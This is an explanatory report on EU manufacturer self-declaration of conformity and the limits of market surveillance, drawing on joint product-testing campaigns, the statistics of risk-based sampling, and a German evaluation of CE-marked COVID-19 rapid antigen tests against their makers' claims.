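# Manufacturer self-declaration of conformity, and whether market surveillance can catch AI systems that do not comply

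## How manufacturers certify their own products in the EU

Under self-declaration of conformity, a manufacturer can sell a product in the European Union (EU) after assessing it against the legal requirements and signing a statement that it meets them. No public body approves the product first. National authorities examine a small share of goods later and can order corrections, remove products from the market or impose fines. Most electrical goods, many toys and much machinery are sold this way, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the procedure to most of the artificial intelligence systems it classes as high-risk.

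Conformity assessment is the legal name for any procedure that shows, before sale, whether a product meets the requirements. In self-declaration, the manufacturer does the whole assessment alone.

### A phone charger, from design to sale

A company that wants to sell a plug-in phone charger must first work out which laws apply. The Low Voltage Directive (2014/35/EU) covers electrical safety, the Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive (2014/30/EU) covers interference to and from other equipment, and the RoHS Directive (2011/65/EU) covers lead and other hazardous substances. Ecodesign rules limit how much energy the charger may waste.

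These laws give few technical details. The Low Voltage Directive requires that equipment protect people against electric shock and dangerous temperatures, but it does not specify how thick the insulation must be. Specific figures are in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. The usual safety standard for chargers, EN 62368-1, sets, among other things, the minimum distance between the mains circuit and the low-voltage output that the user touches, and the test voltage that the insulation between them must withstand. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers until they have evidence that it does not. The EU has more than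 3,600 such standards, according to a Commission proposal in the files of the Danish parliament's European committee, Europaudvalget (2025).

Standards are voluntary, but a company that chooses another technical solution must itself demonstrate that the charger meets the general requirements. The maker of a new kind of product may have no other option, because a standard takes six years on average to develop. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out proposals of October 2026 with which the Commission hopes to cut that to four. For some products, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" when the standards organisations do not deliver, though industry dislikes them. Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that under a political deal of June 2026 the Commission may adopt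 them without first asking the standards organisations, but only as a last resort, and that the power lapses after 48 months. Where neither a standard nor a common specification is available, the manufacturer has to interpret the law on its own, and an authority that later disagrees has no agreed benchmark for judging the product.

Once the design is settled, the company tests samples. For a charger, the law lets the company use its own laboratory or pay an outside one. The test reports go into the technical documentation, a file that also contains a description of the product, circuit diagrams, a risk analysis and a list of the standards applied. The company keeps this file for ten years after it places the product on the market and shows it to authorities on request, but does not send it to anyone beforehand. The company must also make sure that every charger leaving the factory matches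 the design it tested. One small capacitor often bridges the gap between the mains side and the output side, and a factory that switches to a cheaper one can make a safe design dangerous without any change to the file.

The company then draws up the EU declaration of conformity, a short document that identifies the charger, lists the laws and standards, and includes the standard statement that it is "issued under the sole responsibility of the manufacturer". By signing it, the company becomes legally responsible for the product's compliance. The declaration may soon no longer need to be on paper. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Directives as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026) lists all three directives among the laws to change, and under the Council's position manufacturers could share declarations digitally, according to the CADE Project's *EU Council backs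 measures on digitalisation and common specifications*.

Finally, the company itself prints the CE marking, the letters "CE", on the casing. The marking makes the same claim as the declaration and is not an official approval. If an independent body has taken part in controlling production, its four-digit number appears next to the letters, but a charger normally has no such number.

Many chargers come from outside the EU, where European authorities cannot easily reach the manufacturer. The law therefore requires chargers and many other goods to have a responsible company inside the EU. This may be an importer, a representative or, if there is neither, the warehouse firm that ships the parcels. The company must verify that the declaration and the technical documentation exist and be able to hand them over, but it does not have to test whether they are true.

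### When an outside examiner has to take part

The EU's conformity assessment procedures are called modules and are labelled A to H. Self-declaration is Module A. In most of the others, a notified body does part of the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a Member State has designated to do this work. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

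| Route | Who examines what | Typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | The manufacturer alone assesses design and production | Phone charger, sunglasses |
| Module A2 | As in A, with supervised product checks at random intervals | Medium-risk pressure equipment |
| Module B with C | A notified body examines the design; the manufacturer alone answers for production | Safety shoes |
| Module B with D | A notified body examines the design and audits quality control in production | Respirator masks |
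| Module G | A notified body examines each individual unit | One-off pressure vessel |
| Module H | A notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system | High-risk pressure equipment |

The law for each product group names the modules a manufacturer may use. The choice usually depends on how badly a faulty product could hurt someone and whether the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards in full. For protective equipment, it depends on the severity of the harm. Makers of sunglasses, which guard against a minor harm, declare conformity on their own. Safety shoes need an examination of the design, and respirators, whose failure could kill, also need continuing supervision of the factory. For toys, the choice depends on standards. A toymaker that follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements may use Module A, but one that departs from them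 has to send the toy to a notified body.

Even the strictest of these routes differs from a government licence. Medicines and new car models, which are outside the module system, need a public authority's permission before sale.

### Why lawmakers gave up prior approval

The system grew out of governments' failure to agree on technical rules. Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing detailed technical requirements for each product into its directives, and every government held a veto. The European Commission's official handbook, *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this period the "Old Approach". Negotiations took years, and a specification could be out of date by the time ministers signed it. Meanwhile, a manufacturer might need separate approval in each country where it wanted to sell.

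In 1985 the Member States adopted the New Approach, under which legislators would set only the essential requirements and standards organisations would work out the technical details. The modules followed in the early 1990s, and in 2008 the EU brought both into the New Legislative Framework, which has two parts. Decision No 768/2008/EC is a set of model provisions, including the modules, that lawmakers copy into each product law. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 deals with the accreditation of testing bodies. It also covered checks on products already on sale until 2019, when, as Ashton recounts, a separate regulation took over that subject.

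The EU relies on manufacturers partly because, as the 2008 decision states, they know the design and production process in detail and are therefore best placed to assess them. It is also faster and cheaper, since a state laboratory that had to approve every kettle before sale would delay thousands of harmless products to stop a few bad ones. But the public gave up the chance to stop a bad product before anyone had bought it. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) traces the AI Act back to the 1985 model and describes the Act as "privatising law-making and law enforcement" within a public framework. In this account, the authorities' task shifts towards monitoring how well companies police themselves. That works only if the authorities can find things out for themselves, so the paper calls for "discovery mechanisms" that allow officials to investigate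 on their own initiative.

### What authorities do after sale

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) sets the general rules for these later checks and has applied since July 2021. Each Member State must designate one or more market surveillance authorities and give them enough money, staff and expertise, though the regulation sets no figures for these resources.

An authority usually begins by asking for the charger's declaration and technical documentation, which it checks for problems such as a test report for a different model, an outdated standard or a missing signature. It may then buy a few chargers, under a false name if necessary, and send them to a laboratory, which opens the casing, measures the distances inside and applies the test voltage. Officials can also inspect premises without warning and demand access to a product's software when they need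 it to assess compliance.

The regulation requires market surveillance authorities to carry out checks "on an adequate scale" rather than on every product, and to choose their targets by risk. They must consider the hazards of the product type, the company's past record, signals from customs, and consumer complaints or media reports. If the company presents a test report from an accredited body, the authority must take due account of it. Once an authority in one country has decided that a product is non-compliant, those in other countries presume the same unless their own investigation concludes otherwise, so a single good test can have effects across the EU.

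When a check finds a fault, the authority normally hears the company and then requires it to fix the fault. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban sales, order a withdrawal to stop goods still in the supply chain from reaching buyers, or order a recall to bring back goods that people already own. National law sets the fines. The regulation requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive but sets no amounts, so the same false declaration can cost a company far more in one country than in another.

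These rules are under revision. The Commission planned a European Product Act for 2026, and the law firm MAAK Law notes that the part on standards appeared on 6 October, three days before an official evaluation of the market surveillance regulation. A draft described in Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. According to Ashton, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, had concluded in April that the problem was enforcement, not the rules. If the committee is right, a new act will help mainly through any money and staff it brings.

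### False declarations and how to count them

A declaration is false if the product does not conform, even if the signatory believed that it did. The remedy depends on the reason. A company that made an honest error, such as misreading a standard, will usually correct the fault once somebody points it out. Companies are less likely to be negligent, for instance by never running the tests or by copying a supplier's file without reading it, if they expect a check. Deception, such as forging a report or sending the laboratory a specially built sample, is the hardest to deal with, because the company prepares for the check and may arrange for the product to pass it.

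The faults also differ in kind. ECOS's *Market surveillance and compliance of products* (2026), a submission by an environmental campaign group, mentions both missing documents and gaps between the values a manufacturer declares and those a laboratory measures. A missing document is formal non-compliance, which covers faults in markings, paperwork or contact details. A gap in measured values is substantive non-compliance, which means the product itself does not meet the requirements. The regulation's definition of non-compliance includes "any failure to comply with any requirement", so a published total can count a wrong postal address alongside a risk of electrocution. The Brussels Times' *Safety shoes failing EU rules spark recalls, bans, and fines* (2026) reports that authorities in eight countries found 82% of 83 models non-compliant, a figure that combines poor puncture resistance with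 missing declarations and CE marks that rub off. The figure also doesn't measure self-declaration, because safety shoes normally go through a notified body.

Interpreting such results requires four quantities. Prevalence is the share of all products on the market that are non-compliant. Coverage is the share of products that an authority checks in a year. Sensitivity is the chance that a check reveals the fault in a non-compliant product. The failure rate is the share of checked products that the authority finds non-compliant, and it is usually the only one of the four reported in the news.

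Suppose that 10,000 models of charger are on sale and 1,000 of them are unsafe, a prevalence of 10%. The authority checks 100 models, a coverage of 1%, and never fails a safe one. Its laboratory test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of the unsafe models tested. A check of documents alone has a sensitivity of 10%, because an unsafe charger can have its paperwork in order.

| How the authority picks and checks 100 models | Unsafe models among them | Unsafe models found | Failure rate | Share of all unsafe models caught |
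|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, laboratory test | 10 | 8 | 8% | 0.8% |
| By risk, laboratory test | 40 | 32 | 32% | 3.2% |
| At random, documents only | 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

The market is the same in every row, yet the failure rate ranges from 1% to 32%. Picking by risk catches four times as many unsafe chargers as picking at random, but it makes the market look far worse than it is. Checking only documents makes it look almost clean. Real campaigns mostly resemble the middle row. In spring 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. Ashton reports that 55% broke the rules, but the authorities had chosen those imports because they carried a particular risk of non-compliance, so the figure does not show how common non-compliance is among all toys.

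The last column matters most to a manufacturer tempted not to comply. Under random selection, the chance of getting caught in a given year is coverage multiplied by sensitivity, here 0.01 × 0.8, or eight in a thousand. If fines were the only deterrent, a fine would have to exceed 125 times the year's saving before breaking the rules cost more than following them. Brand damage, lawsuits and the loss of a big retailer's business may matter more than any fine, and plenty of companies would comply without inspections. But a buyer cannot tell from a CE mark which kind of company printed it. When are rare, imperfect later checks enough to make a claim that nobody verified beforehand worth trusting?

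## What joint product tests in the EU found

The most direct way to check the reliability of manufacturers' declarations is to buy the products and test them. European authorities do this together in two series of EU-funded campaigns. JACOP (Joint Actions on Compliance of Products) belongs to the European Commission's department for the internal market, and CASP (Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products) to its department for justice and consumers.

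The authorities agree on a type of product and a test plan. They then buy samples in their own countries, in shops and online, and send them to an accredited laboratory, while officials check the markings, warnings and instructions. If a sample fails either check, the authorities assess the danger and decide what to demand of the seller. A published "failure" may therefore be a child seat that does badly in a crash test or a heater with a manual in the wrong language.

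### Electronics, toys and gas burners in the 2025 campaign

JACOP 2025 covered eleven product types, of which cheap electronics bears most directly on self-declaration. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* covers these tests. Authorities in 13 countries bought 173 items, such as USB fans, smart watches, garden lights, toasters and hair dryers, at an average price of €10. The laboratory measured lead, cadmium, plasticisers and other substances that the RoHS Directive restricts. Half of the items exceeded a limit. Solder was the most common problem, with 82 failures, mainly because of lead. Soft plastic in cables and plugs accounted for 51. Of the 69 items bought online, 49 failed (71%), compared with 37 of the 104 bought in shops (36%).

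Module A is the only procedure the RoHS Directive provides, so nobody but the manufacturer had vouched for these goods. Each of the 86 items that failed had a false declaration in the sense used here, unless it had no declaration at all. The results do not show whether the manufacturer lied, was careless or trusted a supplier's certificate.

Radio-controlled toys did worse. The European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) covers 88 products, including toy cars, walkie-talkies and electronic pets. In laboratory tests, 53 (60%) broke the rules on interference, often by transmitting outside their permitted frequency band, which can disrupt other people's communications. Counting faulty markings and instructions as well, 71 (81%) broke the rules.

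Some of the other published figures for these toys are inconsistent. The Commission reports that 61 toys, or 63%, had faulty markings, warnings or instructions, but 61 of 88 is 69%. The 63% would be correct if the total were about 97 toys, or if 55 of the 88 had failed. The breakdown by type of toy adds up to 69 failures, which matches neither the laboratory count nor the combined one. The 60% and 81% figures are safer to use because both are consistent with a total of 88.

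The third result comes from the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026), which reports that 54 of 74 gas barbecues, camping cookers and stoves failed. That is 73%, more than the two-thirds in the headline. Of the 54, 31 failed on performance, for example when a camping cooker became dangerously hot, and the other 23 lacked documents or markings. By the time of publication, the authorities had rated 37 of the 54 as low risk and only five as high or serious risk.

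### From refrigerators to shop scales

The 2024 campaign covered 16 product types and involved 65 authorities from 28 countries. The European Commission's *JACOP 2024 Final Rapport de projet* gives an overall result of 268 failures among 407 products, or 66%, but failure rates varied widely by product type. Fifty of the 58 LED tubes meant to replace fluorescent lamps failed, compared with two of the 18 refrigerators. For one of those two refrigerators, the authorities could not carry out the required test on three units. They recorded its energy performance as undetermined, but the totals still count it as a failure.

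Swings, indoor climbing toys and activity towers for children were among the worst groups, with 77 of 89 failing. In laboratory tests, 74 did not meet requirements such as stability or protection against trapped limbs, and authorities rated 50 of the failing toys as a serious or high risk. By contrast, all 17 electric motors met the efficiency requirements, but 15 lacked the product information that the law requires.

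The authorities also bought 16 scales online of the kind that shops and jewellers use, where the law requires accurate weighing. Two lacked a compulsory marking, so the test results cover only the other 14. Only one of those met every requirement tested, according to the European Commission's *EU tests reveal problems with non-automatic weighing instruments sold online* (2026). Twelve failed when the laboratory exposed them to radio waves to check whether nearby transmitters could disturb the reading. Neither price nor country of manufacture seemed to affect the results.

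A CASP campaign the same year tested strings of mains-powered decorative lights, a product similar to the phone charger. The lights come under the Low Voltage Directive, so their makers declare electrical safety themselves. According to the European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report*, 42 of 87 failed at least one laboratory test, most often because of their wiring.

These results are evidence about self-declaration only where manufacturers were allowed to use it. For gas appliances, a notified body must examine the design and help check production. Scales for regulated uses such as selling by weight also require a notified body. Manufacturers of toys, including radio-controlled ones, can usually self-declare only if they apply harmonised standards in full. The laws covering the other goods in the table allow self-declaration for the requirements tested.

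| Product and campaign | Failed in the laboratory | Failed any check | Conformity route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap electronics, JACOP 2025 | 86 of 173 (50%) | 91 of 173 (53%) | Self-declaration |
| LED tubes, JACOP 2024 | 48 of 58 (83%) | 50 of 58 (86%) | Self-declaration |
| Decorative lights, CASP 2024 | 42 of 87 (48%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | Self-declaration |
| Refrigerators, JACOP 2024 | 1 of 18 (6%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | Self-declaration |
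| Electric motors, JACOP 2024 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 (88%) | Self-declaration |
| Radio-controlled toys, JACOP 2025 | 53 of 88 (60%) | 71 of 88 (81%) | Self-declaration if standards applied in full |
| Swings and climbing toys, JACOP 2024 | 74 of 89 (83%) | 77 of 89 (87%) | Self-declaration if standards applied in full |
| Gas appliances, JACOP 2025 | 31 of 74 (42%) | 54 of 74 (73%) | Notified body |
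| Shop scales, JACOP 2024 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | Notified body |

The failures in the last two rows cannot be blamed on self-declaration alone. A barbecue may fail because the factory changed the design after a notified body approved it, or because the seller never went to a notified body and printed the CE marking anyway. The published results do not show which happened. Some of the tested goods are not covered by the CE system. Intertek (2026), a testing company, notes that 37% of 132 garments in JACOP 2025 had incorrect fibre labels, but clothing makers sign no EU declaration of conformity for those labels.

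### Faulty paperwork and faulty products

Failure rates are sometimes much higher when they include faulty warnings and markings as well as failed laboratory tests. In the European Commission's *CASP2022 Final Report*, 20 of 145 magnetic toys failed in the laboratory (14%), but 80 failed once officials had also checked the warnings and markings (55%). For chemicals in toys, the rate rose from 9% to 37%. Reading the combined figures as the share of dangerous toys would overstate the danger about fourfold. Paperwork failures still matter, however, since a missing warning about swallowed magnets can itself lead to an injury.

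Faulty paperwork can also be a sign of a faulty product. In the electronics campaign, 86 items exceeded a chemical limit, 41 had faulty markings or documents, and 91 had at least one of these problems, so 36 had both (86 + 41 − 91). Of the items with faulty paperwork, 88% also exceeded a chemical limit, compared with 38% of those whose paperwork was in order. Checking only markings and documents would have flagged 36 of the 86 items that exceeded a limit. This sensitivity of 42% is well above the 10% assumed earlier for the unsafe chargers, but the check would still have missed 50 items with too much lead or plasticiser.

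Paperwork faults do not predict failed tests for every type of product. If officials had used paperwork to find inefficient motors, they would have suspected 15 efficient ones. In JACOP 2024, 16 of 44 disposable gas cartridges had labelling or documentation faults, but all 39 tested in the laboratory passed.

The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a recent "sweep" of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. Authorities checked whether each listing gave the manufacturer's details, a responsible person in the EU and information identifying the product, but did not test the products themselves. They found all three in 58% of listings and sent marketplaces 560 orders about the rest. A year earlier the figure was 52% of 1,741 listings, according to the toy fair Spielwarenmesse. That is a small improvement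 at best, since the earlier sweep covered only baby care items and more marketplaces.

Both sweeps applied the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods that have no specific EU law of their own and does not require a CE marking. The 42% measures how traceable online goods are and is not a failure rate for self-declared products. It also doesn't show how many goods are unsafe, because a pram listed without an EU contact may be safe, and one with a complete listing can have a faulty brake.

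### How targeting inflates the failure rate

Even the laboratory figures do not measure how common non-compliant products are on the market, because the authorities pick their samples by risk. They start with suspicious product types. CASP 2024, for example, tested toy slime again because an earlier campaign had found so many failures. Within each type, they tend to buy the models that look most doubtful. The Commission writes in its 2022 CASP report that the results "do not provide a statistically solid picture" of the single market, and it attaches similar warnings to the 2024 campaigns.

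Test results from Britain, whose product rules still resemble the EU's, have the same problem. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* reports that 464 of the 583 products tested in 2024–25 (80%) were non-compliant. The regulator states that such rates "cannot be used to estimate national compliance levels", because local officers pick goods that have already raised concerns.

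The effect can be large. Suppose a market has 1,000 models, 100 of them non-compliant. Because officials know what to look for, they have a one in ten chance of picking any given non-compliant model, but only a one in 100 chance of picking any given compliant one. On average, they will buy ten of the 100 non-compliant models and nine of the 900 compliant ones. Their sample of 19 then has a failure rate of 53%, although only 10% of the market is non-compliant.

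In general, if *p* is the prevalence and officials are *k* times as likely to pick a non-compliant product as a compliant one, the expected failure rate *f* is

*f* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

provided that the test makes no mistakes. Turned round, the formula gives the prevalence behind an observed failure rate:

*p* = *f* / (*f* + *k*(1 − *f*))

The next table applies this to four sets of laboratory results. The last row comes from EEPLIANT 3, an EU-funded project in which authorities tested 265 energy-using products. Of these, 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026).

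| Laboratory result | Failure rate in the sample | Prevalence if *k* = 3 | Prevalence if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled toys, interference | 60% | 34% | 13% |
| Cheap electronics, hazardous substances | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Decorative lights, electrical safety | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Energy-using products, performance | 43% | 20% | 7% |

Nobody has measured *k*, and it surely differs between products. An official can spot a suspicious brand name, a very low price or a badly printed CE marking, but cannot see lead in solder. A *k* of ten therefore seems high for hidden faults when officials compare similar goods. But choosing to test €10 gadgets leaves out the better-known brands, which raises the failure rate before officials pick any items.

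Authorities can select products for risk more than once in the same operation. In spring 2025, they checked toys and small electronic devices, focusing on risky imports, and then sent a selection of the products to laboratories. The laboratories found 84% of these dangerous, according to EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser*. If the authorities sent the items that looked worst, that percentage applies only to the most suspicious products in a group already chosen for risk.

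The laboratories usually test only selected clauses of a standard, so a product can pass despite a fault they did not test for. This lowers the failure rate, whereas targeting raises it. The failure rate also counts every sample equally, whether it is a best-selling refrigerator or a gadget that sold 50 units, so even a perfect estimate of the share of bad models would not give the share of bad products in people's homes.

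### How common non-compliance may be

The best-known estimate of non-compliance across a wider market covers products sold under the EU's ecodesign and energy labelling laws. In 2019, the Commission used EU-funded test projects and data from Member States to estimate that around 10 to 25% of these products were non-compliant. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies, repeated the figure in a 2020 report and is often treated as its source. When the auditors asked for a breakdown, the Commission could not provide one. As part of the same estimate, the Commission put the loss at about 10% of the energy savings that the laws should bring, or 174.8 terawatt-hours a year by 2020, roughly the annual electricity consumption of Sweden and Hungary combined.

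So the estimate rests partly on the same sort of targeted testing, with a correction that outsiders cannot check. The auditors warned that the project results did not apply to the market as a whole. It is also unclear how the 10 to 25% divides between wrong documents and wasteful appliances. Still, the estimate is compatible with the later tests. If 10 to 25% of products were non-compliant, officials would have to be between about two and seven times as likely to pick a non-compliant product as a compliant one to get the 43% failure rate in EEPLIANT 3, which seems plausible for people who do this for a living.

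The Commission has not produced a better number since. In its June 2026 report on energy labelling, it notes that compliance relies mainly on self-declaration, except for boilers, and finds "persistent and significant non-compliance levels". But it says the overall level is difficult to estimate because checks are almost always risk-based.

Random sampling would settle much of this. Authorities tested 407 products in JACOP 2024, and a random sample of that size from a single market could have measured a true prevalence of 10% to within about three percentage points. For energy-labelled goods, they could draw the sample from EPREL, the EU's product database, in which suppliers have registered around two million models. But most of the money would go on testing products with nothing wrong with them. The Commission puts the typical cost of testing at €1,000 to €10,000 per model, so an authority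 with a small budget has good reason to test suspicious products instead. Without at least an occasional random sample, though, it can't tell whether a change in the failure rate reflects a change in the market or in how well its officials pick out bad products.

For goods under the ecodesign and energy labelling laws, the Commission's 10 to 25% remains a reasonable working range. For cheap electronics, decorative lights and radio-controlled toys, the laboratory results suggest that roughly 10 to 35% have a substantive fault, if officials are three to ten times as likely to pick a faulty product as a sound one. A figure below 5% is hard to believe for these goods. It would mean that officials were almost 20 times as likely to pick an electronic gadget with too much lead or plasticiser as one without, and almost 30 times as likely to pick a toy that causes interference as one that doesn't,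 although neither fault is visible from outside. A figure as high as 50% is also unlikely, because it would mean that the authorities' targeting had almost no effect. Large household appliances may do considerably better, judging by the refrigerators, though 18 models is a small sample.

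## COVID-19 rapid tests checked against their makers' claims

Officials in the joint campaigns mostly bought products they already suspected, so the campaigns' failure rates could not show how many declarations on the market were false. German laboratories came closer to such a figure for rapid antigen tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran 122 CE-marked tests on the same set of samples, and 26 fell short of the minimum standard applied to all of them.

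A rapid antigen test is a small kit, usually a plastic cassette, that shows a line if a nose or throat swab contains enough viral protein. The EU's old directive on in vitro diagnostics (98/79/EC), which covered medical tests of samples from the body, let makers of kits for professional use declare conformity themselves. They could certify COVID-19 tests as "low-risk" products with no independent check, according to *Rapid Antigen Tests for SARS-CoV-2* by the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German federal agency that led the comparison. For home kits, a notified body had to assess studies in which lay people did the test, but national authorities could waive this because of the emergency.

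The directive required a kit to perform as its maker stated. It set no minimum detection rate (the share of infected samples in which a kit finds the virus, called sensitivity in medical papers). A maker could therefore choose its own figure, run its own study to support it and sign the declaration.

### How the laboratories compared the kits

Germany paid for millions of rapid tests and, to avoid paying for useless ones, reimbursed only kits on an official list. To get a kit listed, its maker had to document that it detected more than 80% of infected people in their first week of symptoms and gave a negative result for more than 97% of uninfected people. The makers ran or commissioned the studies behind these figures. The health ministry then asked independent laboratories to check kits from the list. *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer,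 Filomena and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for kits examined between September 2020 and April 2021.

The laboratories tested every kit on a panel of 50 samples, each mixed from the swabs of up to ten infected people. They knew how much virus each sample contained by using PCR, which copies viral genetic material in cycles, roughly doubling it each time. The Cq value is the number of cycles needed to get a signal, so a lower Cq means more virus in the sample. A Cq of 25 corresponded to about a million copies of viral RNA per millilitre, and a Cq of 30 to about 30,000. The samples' Cq values ranged from 17 to 36.

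Technicians soaked up a measured drop of each sample with the kit's own swab and followed the maker's instructions. Two of them read each result independently, and any disagreement counted as a positive, which favoured the kit. To pass, a kit had to detect at least 75% of the samples with a Cq of 25 or less, the range in which people are most likely to be infectious. The laboratories replaced four samples partway through, so the pass mark was 14 out of 18 for some kits and 13 out of 17 for others.

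### Who passed and who failed

Of the 122 kits, 96 passed (79%) and 26 failed (21%). The differences between them were very large, even among those that passed.

| Kit | Detected at very high viral load (Cq 17–25) | Detected at high viral load (Cq 25–30) | Detected in whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Spring and Toda Coronadiag, the best overall | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| Beijing Beier, the lowest overall score among the passes | 78% | 0% | 28% |
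| Cleartest, the nearest to passing among the failures | 67% | 0% | 24% |
| Beijing Savant and Unibioscience, the worst | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each kit's result depended on only 17 or 18 samples, so one sample moved its score by about six percentage points. This matters little because not many kits were close to the pass mark, and none scored between 67% and 76%. The choice of pass mark has a larger effect, as Scheiblauer and colleagues' results for each kit imply that 29 would have failed at 80% and 47 at 90%.

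Two other kits also scored 0% in the original results, but for a different reason. According to the *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022), they showed a faint line for every sample, including the negative controls. If the laboratories had tested only infected samples and counted every line as a positive, both kits would have appeared to detect every infection.

The 21% is better evidence of prevalence than the failure rates from the joint campaigns, because the laboratories did not target suspicious kits. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut describes the selection as random, though Scheiblauer and colleagues do not explain how they drew the sample. But every maker on the reimbursement list had already presented a study, which probably kept out some of the worst products. The laboratories also tried to test each design only once, although companies often sold the same cassette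 under several names. About a fifth is therefore a fair estimate for the designs on the German list, but the share was probably higher among all kits on sale in Europe.

The evaluation continued after the published study. By 14 December 2021 the laboratories had examined 245 kits, of which 46 failed, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Tests Suitable for Detecting Omicron Infection* (2021). After the first 122 kits, 20 of the next 123 failed, or 16%. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the laboratories had switched to a new panel and the total includes some home kits without CE marking that were meant for sale under a special German approval.

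The institute published the result for every kit by name and reported the failures to the agency that kept the reimbursement list, and the agency removed those kits. Removal did not itself ban a kit from sale, but it cut the maker off from publicly funded testing. Because the kits were bought largely with public money, this may have hurt makers more than a fine.

### What the makers had promised

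The 75% threshold in the German test was a condition for payment, not part of the directive, so failing the test did not automatically make a declaration false. However, nearly all the makers stated a detection rate above 90% in their kits' instructions. A kit that detected none of the most heavily infected samples is very unlikely to have performed as its maker stated.

Kits that did somewhat better are harder to compare with their makers' claims, because a maker could reach 90% honestly, in a narrow sense, by choosing patients with a lot of virus or by testing very few people. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest both explanations. *Accuracy of package inserts that accompany SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen tests* (Bigio, MacLean and colleagues, 2023) compared the detection rates in the instructions of 22 kits with those in independent studies of people with symptoms. The makers' rates were 12 percentage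 points higher on average. For 12 of the kits, the difference was too large to be chance, and no maker had significantly understated its kit's performance.

Several of those kits were also in the German evaluation. The maker of the Coris Respi-Strip reported a detection rate of 79% from its own studies, but independent studies found 34%. In Germany the kit detected a third of the samples with very high viral loads and failed. The maker of the Exdia kit claimed 94%, while one independent study with 90 infected people found 52%. Exdia still passed in Germany with 100%, because it worked well on samples with a lot of virus. The German threshold caught kits that barely worked, but a kit could pass even if its maker had exaggerated its performance considerably.

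Some tests approved by a regulator also fell short of their makers' claims. Australia's regulator had to approve home kits before sale, and it sorted them into categories from "acceptable" to "very high" sensitivity using the makers' own estimates, so any errors in those estimates carried over into the categories. Bell, Li and colleagues (2023), in *COVID‐19 rapid antigen tests approved for self‐testing in Australia*, found independent studies for only eight of the 53 approved kits. Detection rates in those studies were between 8 and 88 percentage points below the makers' figures. Poor self-swabbing at home may explain some of the difference, but rates were also low in some studies where staff supervised the swabbing.

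### Why the bad kits were easy to expose

The German laboratories had several advantages that most market surveillance authorities lack. A rapid test has one main function, and a laboratory can express how well it works as a percentage. Two government institutes had already agreed on minimum requirements, which settled what counted as failure. The AI Act sets no comparable figures. The laboratories tested every kit on the same samples, so a maker could not blame a poor result on unusual patients when most of its competitors had passed. They could do this using only the kits and instructions, without seeing the makers' files.

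Building the panel of test samples required swabs from many infected people, PCR measurements and freezers at −80 °C. Six institutions or groups of laboratories shared the work at first, then the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut and the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, continued without the others. Testing the first 122 kits nearly used up the panel, so the laboratories had to prepare another and calibrate it against the old one.

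The evaluation also left important faults untested. It measured how many infected samples a kit detected but not how often the kit gave a false positive, so a kit that wrongly flagged one healthy person in ten could have passed. EU experts later told governments to take particular care with COVID recovery certificates based on kits evaluated only in this way. The laboratories could not check whether quality varied between batches, and their experienced technicians could read faint lines that a person at home might miss.

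### The slow move to notified bodies

Before the pandemic, the EU had decided to end self-declaration for most diagnostics. Regulation (EU) 2017/746, which replaced the old directive, sorts products into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Makers can still declare conformity on their own for most class A products, but products in all other classes need a notified body. The regulation began to apply on 26 May 2022, and from that date new antigen kits could no longer enter the market on self-declaration alone, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Information on Which Rapid Antigen Tests for the Direct Detection* (2022). A few weeks later, Germany discontinued its own comparison table and tied reimbursement to a common EU list.

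Lawmakers more than once gave extra time to products that makers had already declared compliant under the old directive. The main reason for the latest extension was a lack of notified bodies, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers. Lawmakers also feared that hospitals would run short of tests that worked well but had no certificate yet. Self-declared products in class D can now stay on sale until the end of 2027, those in class C until the end of 2028 and those in class B until the end of 2029, if their makers meet a series of interim deadlines.

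Two of those deadlines fell in 2026 for makers of self-declared class C products, which include many cancer tests. They had to apply to a notified body by 26 May, according to DNV's *Class C IVD manufacturers*, and sign a contract with one by 26 September, according to BSI's *(EU) 2024/1860*. Both companies certify products, so they have an interest in makers taking the dates seriously. A signed contract does not mean that the notified body has finished examining the product, and a laboratory may still lawfully buy a cancer test that only its maker has assessed, more than four years after the regulation took effect.

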